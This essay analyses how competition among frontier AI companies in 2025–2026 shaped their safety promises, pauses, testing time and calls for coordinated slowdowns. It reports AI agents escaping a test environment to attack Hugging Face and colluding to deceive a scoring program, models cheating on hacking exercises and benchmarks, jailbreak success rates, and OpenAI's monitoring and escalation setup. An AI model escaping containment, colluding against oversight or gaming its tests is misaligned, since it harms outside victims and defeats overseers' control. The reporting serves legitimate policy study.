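Companies also have a commercial reason to prevent cheating, even if they care little about the public, because a customer who pays an agent to fix a program wants a working program. Misuse of a model to make weapons is closer to shared harm, because most of the victims are not customers. In Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attempt to get past them succeeded 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently, someone who tried 15 times would have a 19% chance of getting past the safeguards on OpenAI's model and a 59% chance with Google's. Neither figure is reassuring, but the comparison agrees with the table.

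A good score also doesn't rule out a serious accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scoring program. Four months later, OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The company may have fixed much of the problem by then, or the test may not reproduce the conditions that caused the attack.

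The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the AI Security Institute gave hacking exercises with clear rules to five models from two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. All five tried to get around the rules. The institute didn't include other companies' models, so its results can't show whether the leaders are better than their rivals.

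Costly decisions may be better evidence of caution than grades, because a careless company is less willing to make them. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. But the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses and then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Differences between the companies can't explain a change that all four made, so it falls under the response effect.

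### Promises to pause

Following the same companies over time helps separate the response effect from selection. Eight companies appear in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Safety Index. Four got a lower grade the second time, three got the same grade, and only Meta improved. Some of the decline could come from changes in the grading, because the institute added two indicators and one expert.

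Companies' promises to pause provide more direct evidence. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The Future of Life Institute says version 3.0 of the policy walked back Anthropic's pause commitments, and now urges the company to reverse that change. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits.

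Some of the companies say they made their commitments depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers call the changes a "moving goalpost" and argue that they have undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

By April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right in its framework to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It said it wouldn't do this lightly and would keep its own safeguards "more protective". The news report attributed the change to growing competitive pressure, which is plausible, but OpenAI didn't describe it that way.

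A clause like this is more likely to be triggered when there are more rivals, because any one of them can trigger it. If each rival independently had a 10% chance per year of releasing such a system, the chance that OpenAI would be allowed to loosen its requirements in a given year would be 10% with one rival and 41% with five. The least careful competitor could then lower a leader's standards without coming close to winning. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective limits how far its standards could fall.

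The companies' frameworks grew longer while their promises to pause unilaterally weakened. The Future of Life Institute links the added length to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI uses California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act to define which models the document covers, and says it will update the document as legal requirements change. The race models predict this combination, because legal rules bind rivals too.

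The promises may have weakened for reasons other than rivalry. Companies gave up almost nothing by promising to pause in 2023, because the dangerous abilities the promise referred to didn't exist yet. By 2026 some models were close to the limits or past them, so keeping the promise would have meant giving up sales. Even a company without competitors might have regretted making it. The references to competitors are evidence that rivalry played some part, but companies also have a reason to blame rivals for an unpopular decision.

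### Time for testing

The most direct sign that companies are responding to competition would be shorter testing before release. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days to examine new models, while earlier testers had months. Better tools could explain part of the difference, because automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks.

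Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. If each model needed two months of testing, Google would have had to test several at once.

A fast series of releases doesn't prove that Google tested each model less. Neon scored only one point higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and a company can reasonably spend less time testing a small improvement than a new design. But a company that tests each small improvement lightly might miss a danger that builds up over several of them.

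Competition has not pushed every decision in the same direction, since companies have also held models back. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown security flaws, and counts it among systems that companies considered too consequential to release without tight restrictions. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, and the US government ordered its suspension within days. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first and delayed others.

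### OpenAI stops twice

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had voluntarily slowed down, something a company under heavy competitive pressure should be least willing to do. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It had also put its largest training run on hold. Some other work stayed paused for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI was moving its projects to more secure environments, starting with safety projects.

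The company also expanded its monitoring. Automated classifiers inspect a model's activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to stop the training run or test.

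The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, a six-month training run would take a little over seven months. OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* points out that such costs would make it harder for new companies to enter the race. A safety measure like this could therefore reduce the number of competitors as well as the risk each one takes, if rivals adopted it too.

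OpenAI paused again the following month. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

Both pauses followed incidents, so the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was reacting to evidence of danger. But incidents didn't lead every company to pause. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause. This may be true, or Anthropic may have said it to justify continuing while a rival slowed down. The attack on Hugging Face was also unusually public and had an outside victim, which gave OpenAI more to lose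 by carrying on.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position because of the August pause. Within weeks it released GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164. In November, OpenAI was still in the top two. The two pauses lasted about three and a half weeks in total and covered only part of the company's work, so we can't infer from them how a longer stop would affect a company's position. But they show that a leader can take short breaks and stay in contention, even when its main rival doesn't pause.

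### Asking for a common brake

As companies weakened their promises to pause alone, their leaders increasingly asked for arrangements that would bind everyone. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026), signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories want the means to slow down but aren't calling for an immediate pause. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technology and rules, because no company or country can slow the race alone.

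According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI would accept a pause only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under the same verifiable terms. No company has promised to pause first. The proposals also don't specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if none did. The companies' own statements describe a milder problem, in which each would stop if all the others stopped. If they really would, the game has two equilibria, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model at intermediate levels of danger.

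Reliable verification might be enough to solve the milder problem, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties. Public statements can't show which game the companies are playing, because a company that intended to keep racing would also have a reason to say it would stop if everybody else did.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the warnings became blunter in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger also believes that Anthropic is doing its best, so he and Coxon disagree about whether the company is careless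 or trapped by the race.

Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress acts. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was more critical of the company, pointing to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company can want regulation in general and oppose a particular bill, but lobbying against audits is hard to reconcile with asking for a verifiable pause.

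#### The accord and the lawsuit

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories committed themselves to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects no slowdown.

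The companies had asked for mandatory rules but got a voluntary agreement. If competition keeps them from slowing down, such an agreement doesn't solve the problem, because a company loses little by breaking it and still falls behind if it does more than the agreement requires.

A private agreement to slow down would carry legal risks. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

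In most race models, firms can watch one another and slow down together without legal risk. Whatever its merits, the suit shows that real coordination carries this risk, and companies may avoid even harmless discussions if they could lead to a trial.

#### Models that stay inside

In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem can be solved, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't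 make it safe.

If the companies do hold these models back, they will be more cautious about releases but not necessarily about development. A company can keep using a powerful model to do research and build the next one, and the model could escape or cause an accident in the meantime. The race would also become harder to observe, because public rankings like those in the table would no longer show which company is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a joint slowdown is harder to sustain when the race is harder to observe.

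### Many rivals, close rivals or a bigger prize

The number of leading companies hardly changed in 2026, so it explains little about why promises got weaker or why OpenAI paused in August and not in May. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest models throughout the autumn, and the same three companies led the last two editions of the Safety Index. The number of competitors could still be a background cause. If only one company were at the front, no safety framework would need to mention competitors, but the record includes no such period for comparison.

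The leaders are also close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index. Google's best model had 166 points, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and the closest Google had been to the front since February. Lee had reported 164 points for Fable 5.1 earlier in the autumn, so Epoch's revisions are about as large as some of the gaps between rivals.

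The companies are so close that a delay of weeks could change their order, which helps explain why each is reluctant to stop alone. Coxon complained about a race between two companies, not about a crowded industry. But companies in a close race don't always neglect safety. OpenAI paused while competing closely with Anthropic, and the behaviour of some models improved as Google caught up. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, compared with 4.1% for the newer Opus 5.5. The improvement may reflect commercial demand for reliable agents more than concern about catastrophes.

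The potential reward for winning changed the most. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes employees who signed the July statement as writing that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The first company to do so might extend its lead by using AI to build better AI. The same prospect makes the technology more dangerous, so it can explain both why leaders call for restraint and why they don't want to be the only ones to show it.

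The most plausible reading is therefore that a company has a lot to lose by stopping alone when the prize is growing and rivals are close, but that visible incidents sometimes lead companies to stop anyway. This judgement rests on a handful of events that happened at about the same time. The prize, the danger and government attention all grew in 2026, and there is no company for which only one of them changed.

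### Chinese and open-weight developers

Many arguments against slowing down cite Chinese companies. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

Developers further behind generally have worse safety scores. The two highest-ranked Chinese companies on the Safety Index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each got a D−, and DeepSeek failed. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. But weak safety isn't limited to Chinese companies or to countries with light regulation. xAI, an American company, and Mistral, a French one, also failed, and Mistral came last although the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules.

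These rivals are too far behind to explain why a company would refuse a short pause. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that gap is typical, a competitor couldn't close it during a two-week pause, though it could during a year-long one. Another leading American company might well move ahead in two weeks. The gap may be smaller in other areas, and cybersecurity results for open-weight models don't show how far behind Chinese companies' unreleased models are.

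Leaders have some control over the gap because developers who are behind can train their models on the answers of better ones, a technique known as distillation. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Amodei's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" and Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. If followers depend heavily on distillation, a leader that slows its releases also slows the followers, so they are less likely to overtake it than their current speed suggests.

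Anthropic has said it worries about open-weight models partly because of misuse. People can use a downloaded model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and its developer can't withdraw it. A trailing developer can therefore add to total risk even if it never threatens the leader's position. The leader might respond by racing to build defences, or conclude that its own restraint matters less because the dangerous abilities will soon be available anyway.

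So far, Chinese developers seem to influence the leading American companies mostly through government policy. Bessent's argument is a reason for the United States not to impose a common limit, and without one, each American company still has to worry about the others. The companies' condition that China must join any pause has a similar effect. A rival that is months behind can therefore keep the leaders racing against one another, even when it is unlikely to catch them soon.
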